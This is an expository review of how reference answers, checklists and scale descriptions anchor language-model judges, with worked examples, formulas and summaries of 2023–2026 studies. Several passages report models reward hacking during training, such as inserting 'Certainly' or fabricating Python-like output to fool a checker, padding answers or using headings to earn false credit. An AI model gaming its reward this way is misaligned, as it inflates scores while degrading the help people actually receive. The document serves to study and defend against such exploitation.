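# Reference answers, checklists and scale descriptions as anchors for language-model judges

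## Judges, optimizers and three kinds of anchor

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score a piece of text or compare two. Developers use judges because most of what people ask of a chatbot (advice, a summary, a cover letter) has no single correct output that a program could check, and because human graders are slow and expensive. The practice spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the comparisons where neither called a tie, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%.

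Those figures describe text that nobody had optimized for the judge's score. Developers now also train for that score, which rewards anything that raises it, whether or not it helps the person who asked. Researchers have tried to tie the score to substance by adding a reference answer, a checklist of criteria, or a written description of each score level to the judge's prompt. These additions are anchors in the sense that they fix what a score means. They may leave less for optimization to exploit, or they may just give it new surface features to match.

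### From an answer to a score, and from a score to a better score

In pointwise judging, the judge receives an instruction, a question and one answer, and returns a number. With the basic prompt from Zheng and colleagues, the judge writes a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10, in a fixed format so that a program can extract it. The prompt lists factors to consider, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, but doesn't describe the difference between a 6 and a 7.

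In pairwise judging, the judge receives two answers and either picks one or declares a tie. Some judges favour whichever answer comes first, so a careful user runs each comparison in both orders and counts a win only when the judge picks the same answer both times. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so comparing every pair can take many judgements. Pointwise scoring needs fewer, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when someone replaces the judge model.

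An optimizer is any process that changes text, a prompt or a model to raise the judge's score. In best-of-n selection, the simplest kind, a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In revision, a model rewrites its answer in response to the judge's score or comments, often for several rounds. Prompt search tries different instructions on an unchanged model and keeps those whose outputs score best. Reinforcement learning changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

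Much of the reinforcement learning in this field uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model samples a group of answers and the judge scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the words of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

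Only differences within the group count, so a judge's small preferences can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose 15 of 16 answers tie and the last scores 0.01 higher because it has a heading. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of about 3.9, the same as if it had scored 0.5 higher. Real answers also differ in substance, which weakens the effect, but a tiny preference can still steer training when the answers are otherwise about equally good.

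### Style preference

A judge has a style preference when it rewards length, format, tone or self-praise regardless of substance. Zheng and colleagues tested for a preference for length by padding 23 answers with reworded copies of their own list items. One answer about the central dogma of molecular biology explained transcription and translation in a two-item list, and the padded version added a reworded copy of each item before the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 both chose the padded version as more detailed, while GPT-4 marked it down as redundant. Across all 23 answers, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed 91.3% of the time and GPT-4 failed 8.7% of the time.

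Those models are old, and some of the known biases have faded. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five 2026 language models as judges and found that they hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. Format bias has been more persistent, at least in models from 2024 and 2025. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) and one in plain prose. On 30 of those pairs, four of the judges chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average, so readability can explain only a small part of the judges' preference.

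Judges can also have opposite preferences. When one answer was simply an expanded version of the other, Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer one, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter. An optimizer would presumably learn to pad answers for the first two judges and shorten them for the third.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put this into a simple model. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and criteria $\mathcal{R}$, the judge's score is

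$$J(x, y, \mathcal{R}) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of the answer, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is noise. Exploitation means that over the course of training the average of $B$ rises while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls.

Grading the same answer many times and averaging the scores reduces the noise but not the bias. A developer sees only $J$, so they cannot tell which term caused it to rise. Wang and colleagues got around this by planting a known bias in a judge. They also define exploitation fairly strictly, so a run in which quality and bias rise together does not count, even though the score overstates the improvement.

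### One question graded four ways

In an invented example, someone asks a model, "I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen for a sore knee?" Warfarin is a blood thinner. The model replies, "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, so avoid it. Ask your pharmacist which painkiller would suit you. This is a complete and medically accurate answer." The advice is sound but short on detail, and the last sentence only praises the answer.

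With no anchor, the judge's instruction might read:

> Rate this answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. Explain briefly, then give the rating.

The judge might return a 7. The meaning of that score comes from the judge's training, and nothing in the prompt stops the self-praise from influencing the score.

A reference answer is an answer that the developer takes as good or correct and shows to the judge for comparison:

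> Reference answer: "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor agrees, because the two together can cause serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually the safer choice. Get urgent help if you have black stools or bleeding that does not stop." Compare the answer with the reference, note any mistakes, then rate it from 1 to 10.

The judge can now see that the answer omits an alternative painkiller and the warning signs, and it might lower the rating to 5. It still has to decide how much to deduct for each omission, and whether a departure from the reference is a fault. For example, an answer that suggested trying an ice pack first would differ from the reference without being worse.

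A checklist replaces the overall rating with a list of criteria, each of which the judge marks as met or unmet. (Many papers call a checklist a rubric, and some use the same word for descriptions of score levels.)

> For each criterion below, explain briefly whether it holds for this answer, then mark it true or false.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's mark | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against taking ibuprofen with warfarin | 5 | true | 5 |
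| Explains that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 4 | true | 4 |
| Names paracetamol as the usual alternative | 3 | false | 0 |
| Gives at least two warning signs of bleeding | 3 | false | 0 |
| Tells the user to stop warfarin without asking a doctor | −5 | false | 5 |

The judge does not produce the final score here; a program does. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the calculation as follows, with $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ equal to 1 if the judge marks the criterion true and 0 otherwise:

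$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A negative weight marks something undesirable, so the answer earns those points by avoiding it. In the example, $R = (5 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 5)/20 = 0.70$. If the answer had also told the user to stop taking warfarin, it would have scored $9/20 = 0.45$.

Two features of the formula matter once somebody optimizes against it. A blank answer would score $5/20 = 0.25$, because it commits no listed error. The self-praising sentence doesn't change the score, because no criterion mentions it. Mahmoud and colleagues used training data with only positive weights, so the penalty half of the formula had no effect there.

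Details of the grading instruction matter too. In Mahmoud and colleagues' template, a criterion with several parts is met only if every part is met, but a list introduced by "such as" needs only one of its examples. When a criterion describes something undesirable, the judge has to mark whether it is present, not whether the answer is good, which is easy to get wrong.

A scale description keeps the single overall score but spells out what an answer at each level looks like:

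> 5: advises against the combination, explains the bleeding risk, names a safer painkiller and gives warning signs.
> 4: meets level 5, except that it lacks either the safer painkiller or the warning signs.
> 3: advises against the combination and explains the risk, but lacks both the safer painkiller and the warning signs.
> 2: mentions a risk without giving clear advice.
> 1: calls the combination safe, or gives other dangerous advice.
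>
> Choose the level that best fits this answer.

The warfarin answer gets a 3. Some answers will fit no level, such as one that names paracetamol and the warning signs but never explains the risk, and the judge then has to choose a score without a matching description. Levels can also be more mechanical than these. Mahmoud and colleagues asked judges to rate the factual correctness of medical answers from 1 to 7, and tied levels to the number of errors. A 7 meant no detectable errors, a 5 meant one or two minor errors, and a 1 meant many false claims (five or more).

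*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes yes-or-no checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and multi-level descriptions as a compromise between telling answers apart and giving well-calibrated scores. Developers can also combine anchors, either by showing the judge a reference answer alongside a scale description or by using a reference answer to write the checklist. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software framework that reimplements published checklist methods, treats the use of a reference answer as one of the main differences between those methods, along with whether the criteria are weighted.

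### Where the anchors came from

Reference-guided grading for language-model judges goes back to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. In one of their examples, a word problem asked for the total price of some books, and the right answer was $280. GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked directly. But when it judged two answers, $115 and $295, it listed the correct prices and then added them up to $295, misled by the answer it was grading. To address this, Zheng and colleagues had the judge solve the problem separately first, then showed it that solution as a reference while it graded.

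Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) built *Prometheus*, an open model meant to grade by whatever standard a user cared about, such as whether a child could read the text. Each grading prompt described every score from 1 to 5 and included a reference answer that would deserve a 5. For training data, they had GPT-4 expand 50 hand-written scale descriptions to 1,000 and write 100,000 example answers with feedback, then trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the result. They kept answers at different score levels to similar lengths so that the model would not learn to grade by length.

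Several versions of the yes-or-no checklist appeared in 2024. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) split 500 instructions into 2,250 questions and scored models by the share of requirements they met. One instruction asked for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half of them positive, followed by a two-sentence summary. It became eight questions, and a single review that ran to two sentences was enough for a "no" on one of them. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) was designed to improve agreement between judges, since different models often gave the same text different marks on a 1-to-5 scale. People choose the aspects of quality and write the first questions, then a language model adds more and filters them. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

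In the third version, TICK, Cook and colleagues had a language model write the checklist, and they already used it as part of an optimizer. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model wrote two to eight questions for each task and that Cook and colleagues then used the checklists to revise answers over several rounds.

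Most of this early work evaluated existing text. Kim and colleagues suggested that their judge could supply rewards for training, but Lee and colleagues explicitly left training out of scope. An anchor that makes a judge more accurate on fixed answers has therefore passed an easier test than optimizing a model against that judge.

That harder test requires evidence on two questions. The first is whether the anchor reduces the reward for style, so that padding, headings and self-praise no longer raise the score. The second is whether the optimizer learns to exploit the anchor itself, by echoing the reference answer or touching on each criterion without meeting it. In the model of Wang and colleagues, both effects are part of the same term, $B$. An anchor could remove the judge's old biases from that term and add new ones.

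## What an anchor can restrict in principle

When a judge rates an answer from 1 to 10 with nothing to compare it against, a style preference can affect the whole score. A neatly formatted answer with little content could get a 9 without the judge breaking any instruction. With a checklist, a program computes the score from separate verdicts on each item, so headings or self-praise can raise the score only by changing the judge's verdict on an item.

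### The bound on gain from style

Suppose someone rewrites an answer to please the judge without improving its substance. Criteria that the judge already credits have nothing left to give, and unmet criteria that the judge would reject in any style stay rejected. That leaves the unmet criteria that the judge can be led to credit. If $D$ is the set of those criteria, the rewrite can gain at most

$$\Delta R_{\max} = \frac{\sum_{k \in D} |w_k|}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

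(For negative weights, $D$ contains the faults that the judge can be led to overlook. A clearer style may also help the judge notice that an answer meets a criterion, but then the answer deserves the extra credit.)

The warfarin answer scored 0.70 because it missed two criteria worth 3 points each out of 20, so style could add at most 0.30. If the judge would accept "watch for anything unusual" as two warning signs but would never credit a painkiller that the answer doesn't name, style could add at most 0.15. On the unanchored scale, a confident tone alone could raise the same answer from a 7 to a 10.

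The bound is loose for weak answers, which have many unmet criteria, and tightens as answers improve. It also holds only if a program adds up the verdicts. Some developers instead show the judge the whole checklist and ask for one score, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls implicit aggregation. A style preference can then move the whole score again. It can also do so when the judge is given a reference answer or scale description, which can make the judge better informed but isn't used to calculate the score.

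Giving a judge better information can still improve its grading a lot. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had language models grade security reports on invented cloud systems. When asked only for a pass or a fail, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that left out a planted problem, because it had no instruction to check for completeness. With six hand-written checks, it caught every flawed report, though nobody had optimized those reports for the judge.

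A checklist also removes tiny differences in score. Adding a heading to an answer doesn't change its score unless it changes a verdict on the checklist, so GRPO has no small difference to magnify. But a checklist also produces more ties. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that errors among the highest-scoring answers do the most damage in training. They call this restriction double-edged because an excellent answer and a merely great one can easily get the same score. When answers that would otherwise tie get different scores, the cause may be only a judge's mistake.

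### How selection magnifies judge error

An illustration with independent errors shows how much such mistakes can add. A checklist has ten criteria of equal weight, and an answer truly meets four of them. The judge always credits those four. For each of the six unmet criteria, it has a 0.1 chance of giving false credit, meaning that it marks the criterion as met when it isn't. The number of false credits, $X$, then follows a binomial distribution:

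$$P(X = k) = \binom{6}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{6-k}.$$

The average is $6 \times 0.1 = 0.6$, so the average score is 4.6. A developer who tested this judge on ordinary answers would find its scores only slightly too high.

Now a model writes 64 equally good answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If $F(k)$ is the chance that one answer gets at most $k$ false credits, the chance that all 64 do is $F(k)^{64}$. The expected number of false credits in the winning answer is

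$$E[\max X] = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left(1 - F(k)^{64}\right).$$

| $k$ | Chance of exactly $k$ false credits | Chance of at most $k$ | Chance that at least one of 64 answers gets more than $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.984 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.999 | 0.078 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The last column adds up to about 2.7, so the winning answer scores about 6.7. It still meets only four criteria.

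With a 0.02 chance of false credit, the average score is about 4.1. The terms of the sum are about 1.00, 0.31 and 0.01, so the answer that the developer keeps scores about 5.3. Cutting the chance of false credit to a fifth reduces the average false credit by the same factor, but it only halves the false credit in the answer that the developer keeps. Even 0.02 may be optimistic, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that false credits made up at least 4% of all verdicts for every judge they compared.

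The illustration is harsh in one respect, because all 64 answers are equally good. If half of them truly met six criteria, one of those better answers would score highest without a tie about 90% of the time, and a worse answer would do so less than 1% of the time. A better answer would usually be chosen, although the winning score would still be inflated, at about 7.9. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a more general result: selecting for ever higher scores still selects for ever higher quality if the error is independent of true quality and very large errors are rare enough. The theorem assumes that quality has no upper limit, whereas a ten-point checklist has one, but it suggests that bounded errors are safer than unbounded ones.

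Requiring an answer to meet all ten criteria would almost eliminate this kind of luck, because a wrong pass would then require six false credits at once, a one-in-a-million event. But this rule would also fail more correct answers. Asgari and colleagues calculate that ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of correct answers would together pass only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of them.

### Errors that an optimizer can repeat

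Independent errors inflate the score of a lucky answer, but they give a model nothing to learn. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, set this out for a yes-or-no reward. If $r^*$ is the correct verdict, $\rho^+$ the chance of wrongly accepting and $\rho^-$ the chance of wrongly rejecting, the average reward is

$$E[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*.$$

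Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, removes the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves the true signal multiplied by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. With a 0.1 chance of false credit and no wrong rejections, the signal is 0.9 times as strong. Random errors therefore mostly slow training, although Gupta and Joshi note that these errors can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

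A systematic error depends on something in the answer. For example, a judge might credit the warning-signs criterion whenever an answer has the heading "Warning signs", even if the advice underneath is vague. A model that learns to use the heading on every medical question raises its chance of false credit per attempt from 0.1 to nearly 1, so it no longer needs 64 attempts.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the difference by planting errors in a program that checked arithmetic such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. They then made the program accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and still reasoned mostly correctly, but its progress stalled. When the word was "python", the model learned to write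 Python-like code followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

Progress stalls because almost every answer earns full reward, which leaves no differences within a group to learn from. For the same reason, a model would presumably stop learning from a checklist criterion that it can satisfy with a stock phrase.

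The error rate before training is a poor guide to the harm. In another of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the program accepted wrong sums that were close to the right one. Accepting sums only above or only below the right answer let through fewer wrong answers at the start than accepting them on both sides, but it did more damage, probably because it pushed the model to consistently over- or underestimate. The test used small models, arithmetic and errors that the researchers designed, so the effect sizes may not carry over to checklists.

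An optimizer also has to find an error before exploiting it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model never exploited two of the eight planted biases.

Errors can also cluster within a single answer. Suppose the judge in the illustration has a 0.1 chance of crediting all six unmet criteria at once. The average score is still 4.6, but at least one of the 64 answers now gets a perfect 10 more than 99% of the time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) cite such halo effects, where one impression affects several verdicts, as a reason to judge criteria separately. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges graded the whole checklist in one call. Overlapping criteria make clustering worse because one trick can earn the same credit twice, and *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) lists this redundancy as a fault of checklists.

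Adding a second judge helps less than it would if the judges' errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language-model judges with two classifier-like models that return only probabilities. On the errors that a classifier made most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong verdict more than 85% of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent.

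### Qualities that no criterion mentions

All of this is judge error, meaning that the judge gives the wrong verdict on a criterion. A checklist can also omit something that matters, which is incomplete specification. Gupta and Joshi point out that a better judge fixes judge error but not incomplete specification.

If the warfarin answer added the false and dangerous claim that aspirin is a safe substitute, its checklist score would still be 0.70, because no criterion covers that claim or the self-praise. Limiting the score to listed criteria excludes unlisted faults along with irrelevant style. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe this as giving judges a licence to ignore whatever the criteria leave out.

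Desired content is easier to list than every possible fault. An expert can write down the few facts that a good answer about warfarin should contain, but nobody can list in advance every way the answer could be false, overconfident, off the point or too long. Mahmoud and colleagues offer this as a reason why about 90% of the weight in their checklists rewarded answers for including something. Optimizing against such checklists strongly rewards adding material and does little to reward checking it.

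A developer can add a catch-all criterion, such as "contains no dangerous advice". One of Asgari and colleagues' checklists included a criterion for whether a security report mentioned every other real weakness, and it caught all the omissions that the checklist's author had not anticipated. However, that judge could compare the report with a full inventory of the system, whereas a judge of medical advice would often have to rely on its own knowledge. A catch-all criterion also brings back some of the overall judgement that the checklist replaced, although the criterion's weight limits how much that judgement can affect the score.

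*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models formally what happens to unlisted qualities. In the model, a person cares about $L$ attributes, but the optimizer's objective includes only $J < L$ of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it and use the freed resources to improve an attribute in the objective.

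Completeness and brevity compete in roughly this way, because each added point takes some of the reader's attention. Accuracy needn't compete with completeness so directly, and real training usually stops well short of the optimum, so the theorem is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can do better by changing the objective as optimization proceeds.

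Chen and colleagues describe an even more general proof from CARMO, a 2025 paper. It shows that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true measure of quality that the resulting score does not track at all. This is a serious objection to using one checklist for every task, but it applies less to a checklist written for a single question, where the range of plausible standards is much narrower.

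### Missing sources and single references

A judge can't detect some faults from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that had to answer from retrieved passages. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages didn't give the cost, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three runs, but it flagged the answer once it could read the passages.

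The reply would have been correct if the passages had contained no price. A judge without the passages receives the same text whether or not they contain a price, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts, and any single verdict is wrong in one of the two cases. Even a more capable judge can only guess from prior knowledge. Adding the criterion "agrees with the passages" would help only if the judge also received the passages.

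A reference answer can supply some of the facts the judge is missing. It is best suited to questions with one right answer. When many answers are acceptable, a single reference does little to help the judge tell harmless differences from faults. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on news summaries, adding a correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of showing the judge the article. An optimizer may also get a high score more easily by copying the reference's wording or order than by being right in some other way.

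Using several references could weaken that incentive. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tried having the judge compare the same two answers several times, with a different reference each time, and combining the votes. An answer that merely resembled one reference would have an advantage in only some of those comparisons. But a few references can't represent every good way to write a cover letter.

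### Predictions that experiments can test

If the bound on style matters in practice, headings and self-praise should raise scores less under a checklist than on an unanchored scale, and less still under a more accurate judge. Wang and colleagues did not test the bound directly with their planted biases, because they added the bonus to the total score after the checklist grading, where it could raise the score without changing any verdict.

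Random false credit should stay at about the same rate throughout training, while systematic false credit should grow and take similar forms on many prompts. To measure false credit, researchers grade the same answers with the training judge, whose score is optimized, and with a stronger judge kept out of training. They count a false credit when only the training judge marks a criterion as met. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias in either judge shifts its scores by a constant, so the sign of exploitation is a widening gap between the two judges' scores. This comparison can't detect errors that both judges share.

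An incomplete checklist should produce a different result. The stronger judge should confirm the gains on the checklist, while ratings of overall quality from judges that don't see the checklist should fall. This test is less conclusive because those judges have their own style preferences. Still, a better training judge should shrink the gap in checklist scores more reliably than it prevents the fall in overall quality.

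Reference answers should help most on questions with a single right answer. On open-ended tasks, training against one reference should pull answers toward its wording and structure, and using several references should weaken this effect.

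## How reference answers change a judge's accuracy

If reference answers help most on questions with a single right answer, some of that benefit should appear before any optimization. Researchers can test for it by having a judge grade answers that people have already graded and counting how often the grades match.

### Telling the judge what to do with the reference

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues tested 11 open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, as judges. Each judge compared answers in pairs. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picked the answer that people preferred, averaged over both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 50%. The 1,385 pairs came from five datasets covering everyday instructions, multi-turn chat, summaries written to a specification, and tasks such as classification and rewriting. GPT-4o,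 which is more capable than any of the judges, wrote the references.

| Prompt | Who wrote the reference | Accuracy on all five datasets | Accuracy on the adversarial dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | no reference | 72.3% | 61.7% |
| Improved, reference-free | no reference | 73.7% | 67.8% |
| Reference with little guidance | the judge itself | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Reference with little guidance | GPT-4o | 74.0% | 66.3% |
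| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7% | 74.1% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1% | 74.9% |

Adding a reference answer alone brought the judge's accuracy to 74.0%, barely above the 73.7% that Shi and colleagues got from a better prompt with no reference. Explaining how to use the reference produced larger gains.

The RefEval prompt describes the reference as correct and as an example of a successful answer. It instructs the judge to check facts and numbers against the reference, consider how closely each answer matches it, and treat content that goes beyond it as a flaw. The rest of the wording is almost the same as in the reference-free prompt, so the 5.4-point difference between the two prompts is a reasonable measure of the combined effect of the reference and its instructions.

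In RefMatch, the judge decides which answer is more similar to the reference. It should first identify which features of the reference matter for the instruction, and ignore shared words or formatting if an answer doesn't do what the user asked.

The weaker judges gained most. Compared with the reference-free prompt, RefEval raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 72.3% to 77.5%, but it raised Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen-2.5-14B got slightly worse. Reference quality also mattered. On four of the datasets, Llama-3.1-70B scored 85.6% with GPT-4o's references, 83.4% with references from a much weaker 7-billion-parameter model and 83.2% with none. Having the judge vote over several references added little, raising accuracy from 81.4% with one reference to 82.3% with five.

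References also helped in pointwise judging. When Shi and colleagues had the 11 judges rate answers from 1 to 5 and counted the higher-rated one as the winner, a reference raised accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the gain was smaller, from 80.0% to 81.7%.

RefEval also increased agreement between judges. Two judges picked the same answer in 76.6% of pairs with the reference-free prompt and in 81.4% with RefEval. Shi and colleagues take the increase as a sign that references give judges a common basis for their decisions, but higher accuracy could explain all of it, because judges that are right more often also agree more often. If errors were independent, two judges with 73.7% accuracy would agree on about 61% of pairs, and two with 79.1% accuracy on about 67%. Actual agreement is well above both figures, so the judges tend to make errors on the same pairs, with or without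 a reference.

### Answers that look better than they are

One of the five datasets is directly relevant to style preference. In each of its 319 pairs, the worse answer departs from the instruction but has superficial appeal, such as an engaging tone or better formatting. On this dataset, RefEval scored 13.2 points higher than the plain prompt. The improved wording accounts for 6.1 of those points, and the reference and its instructions for the other 7.1.

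Other methods can produce such a gain without a reference. One has the judge list the drawbacks of each answer separately before comparing them, and it scored 71.5% on these pairs. A prompt that included a question about which answer the judge preferred aesthetically scored only 54.0%, close to guessing. Adding a reference to a version of that prompt raised the score to 62.3%, still below the improved prompt's score without a reference. The prompts differ in other ways, so the aesthetics question may be only part of the reason, but a reference doesn't seem to fully make up for an instruction that invites the judge to reward style.

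Shi and colleagues also tested whether better references would help more capable judges on this dataset. They picked 23 pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged, and an expert improved the references for those pairs without seeing either answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five more correct pairs. Its score could hardly have fallen, because the only references edited were for pairs it had already got wrong. GPT-4.1 provides a better test because the pairs weren't chosen based on its mistakes. Its accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 86.7% to 88.6%.

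Even with RefEval, the 11 open judges chose the worse answer about a quarter of the time, leaving many errors that an optimizer could exploit.

### One right answer or many

Kumar and colleagues found a case in which a correct reference made a judge less accurate. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in machine-written summaries of news articles. Human annotators had already labelled the 632 sentences in the summaries, about half of which contained an error. The judge saw each summary alone, with a human-written reference summary, with the original article, or with both.

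Two measures summarize the results. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that contain an error. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it does not flag. A judge that guesses would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| What the judge saw with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
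|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference | 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Without the article, the judge flagged nearly every sentence. The article helped because it showed the judge that many of those sentences were correct. The reference alone didn't help, and adding it to the article lowered precision from 0.739 to 0.579, removing 82% of the precision the article had added. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same results.

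The likely reason is that good summaries of the same article leave out different things. Suppose an article about a fire reports both its cause and the number of people evacuated. If the reference mentions only the cause, a summary that gives the number is still faithful to the article, but a judge that relies on the reference will find no support for the number and flag it as an error.

When the judge had both the article and the reference, it behaved more as if it had only the reference, even though the article should have decided its verdict. Kumar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the relevant passage in a long article.

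The result reversed on questions with one right answer. The same judge assessed 500 pairs of right and wrong answers to factual questions. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither a reference nor supporting text, 0.852 with the supporting text and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage is almost automatic, because a right answer repeats the reference and is easy to accept. The share of wrong answers that the judge caught is a fairer comparison, and it was only slightly higher with the reference (88.2%) than with the supporting text (85.0%). This test was exploratory, and both results come from one judge, with one dataset for each kind of task.

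The number of acceptable answers explains the contrast within these experiments, but it doesn't explain the result for the 411 pairs of summaries in Shi and colleagues' data. RefEval did better on these than the reference-free prompt, by 74.5% to 71.0%, even though many versions of each summary would have been acceptable and the judges could also read the source document.

The form of the task may explain this. When a judge compares two summaries, both probably contain material that the reference lacks, so unfair deductions for that material partly cancel out. Kumar and colleagues' judge assessed each sentence separately, so every unfair deduction became an error. Neither group tested this explanation. If it is right, a single reference for an open-ended task is safer for comparing two answers than for judging one on its own.

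In a smaller test in *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-teaching tasks, three judges graded answers to 48 tasks against separate criteria. A prompt with a reference answer did about as well as one without, or slightly better, and a version that also asked for step-by-step reasoning did worst. Perhaps the criteria already contained most of the information a reference could add.

### The source matters more than the judge

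A judge often needs the source material for an answer more than an example of a good answer. Kumar and colleagues had three judges decide whether documents supported 1,100 claims. Giving the judges the documents raised their balanced accuracy from between 0.565 and 0.587 to between 0.775 and 0.795. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but using it did almost nothing to make up for a missing document.

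On answers that a system had written from retrieved passages, the judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors when it saw only the source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source text. But it marked more correct text as wrong than when it had the full source.

The judge produced more false positives with irrelevant passages than with none. It averaged 20.9 per error-free answer when given passages from a different question, compared with 12.4 with no passages and 7.5 with the right ones. It also found more real errors with the irrelevant passages than with none, but apparently only because it flagged more text. Counting only the real errors found would therefore make the irrelevant passages seem helpful.

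### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference can anchor a score only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges do by replacing correct references with false ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either a plausible answer, Jens Lehmann, who was also a goalkeeper, or a random one, Joyce John II, who never played football.

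They then wrote two candidate answers for each question, one matching the original reference and the other matching the false one. The judge graded both answers against each reference. This task is trivial for a judge that follows instructions, because it only has to accept an answer that matches the reference in the prompt and reject one that doesn't, even if it would have answered the question differently.

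Many of the 13 judges failed this test. On science questions, replacing the original references with false ones lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 48.7 points with random swaps, from 98.5% to 49.8%, and by 22.0 points with plausible swaps. The failures were worst when the answer agreed with the false reference. A judge that rejected every such answer, as well as every answer that contradicted the false reference, would score exactly 50%. GPT-4o's result with random swaps fits this pattern, and it seems to have required an answer to match both the reference and its own knowledge.

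A further test supports this explanation. Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used that answer as the false reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could grade against a false reference if it matched their own answer. Drops were also larger for stable facts than for fast-changing ones, which a model has presumably learned less firmly.

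Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of language-model judges, noting that larger models were not consistently better and that changes to the prompt didn't solve the problem. But in their own results, GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap, which is evidence against such a general claim. Training a model to reason before answering apparently helped. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions with random swaps, while a version with that training lost only 13.8.

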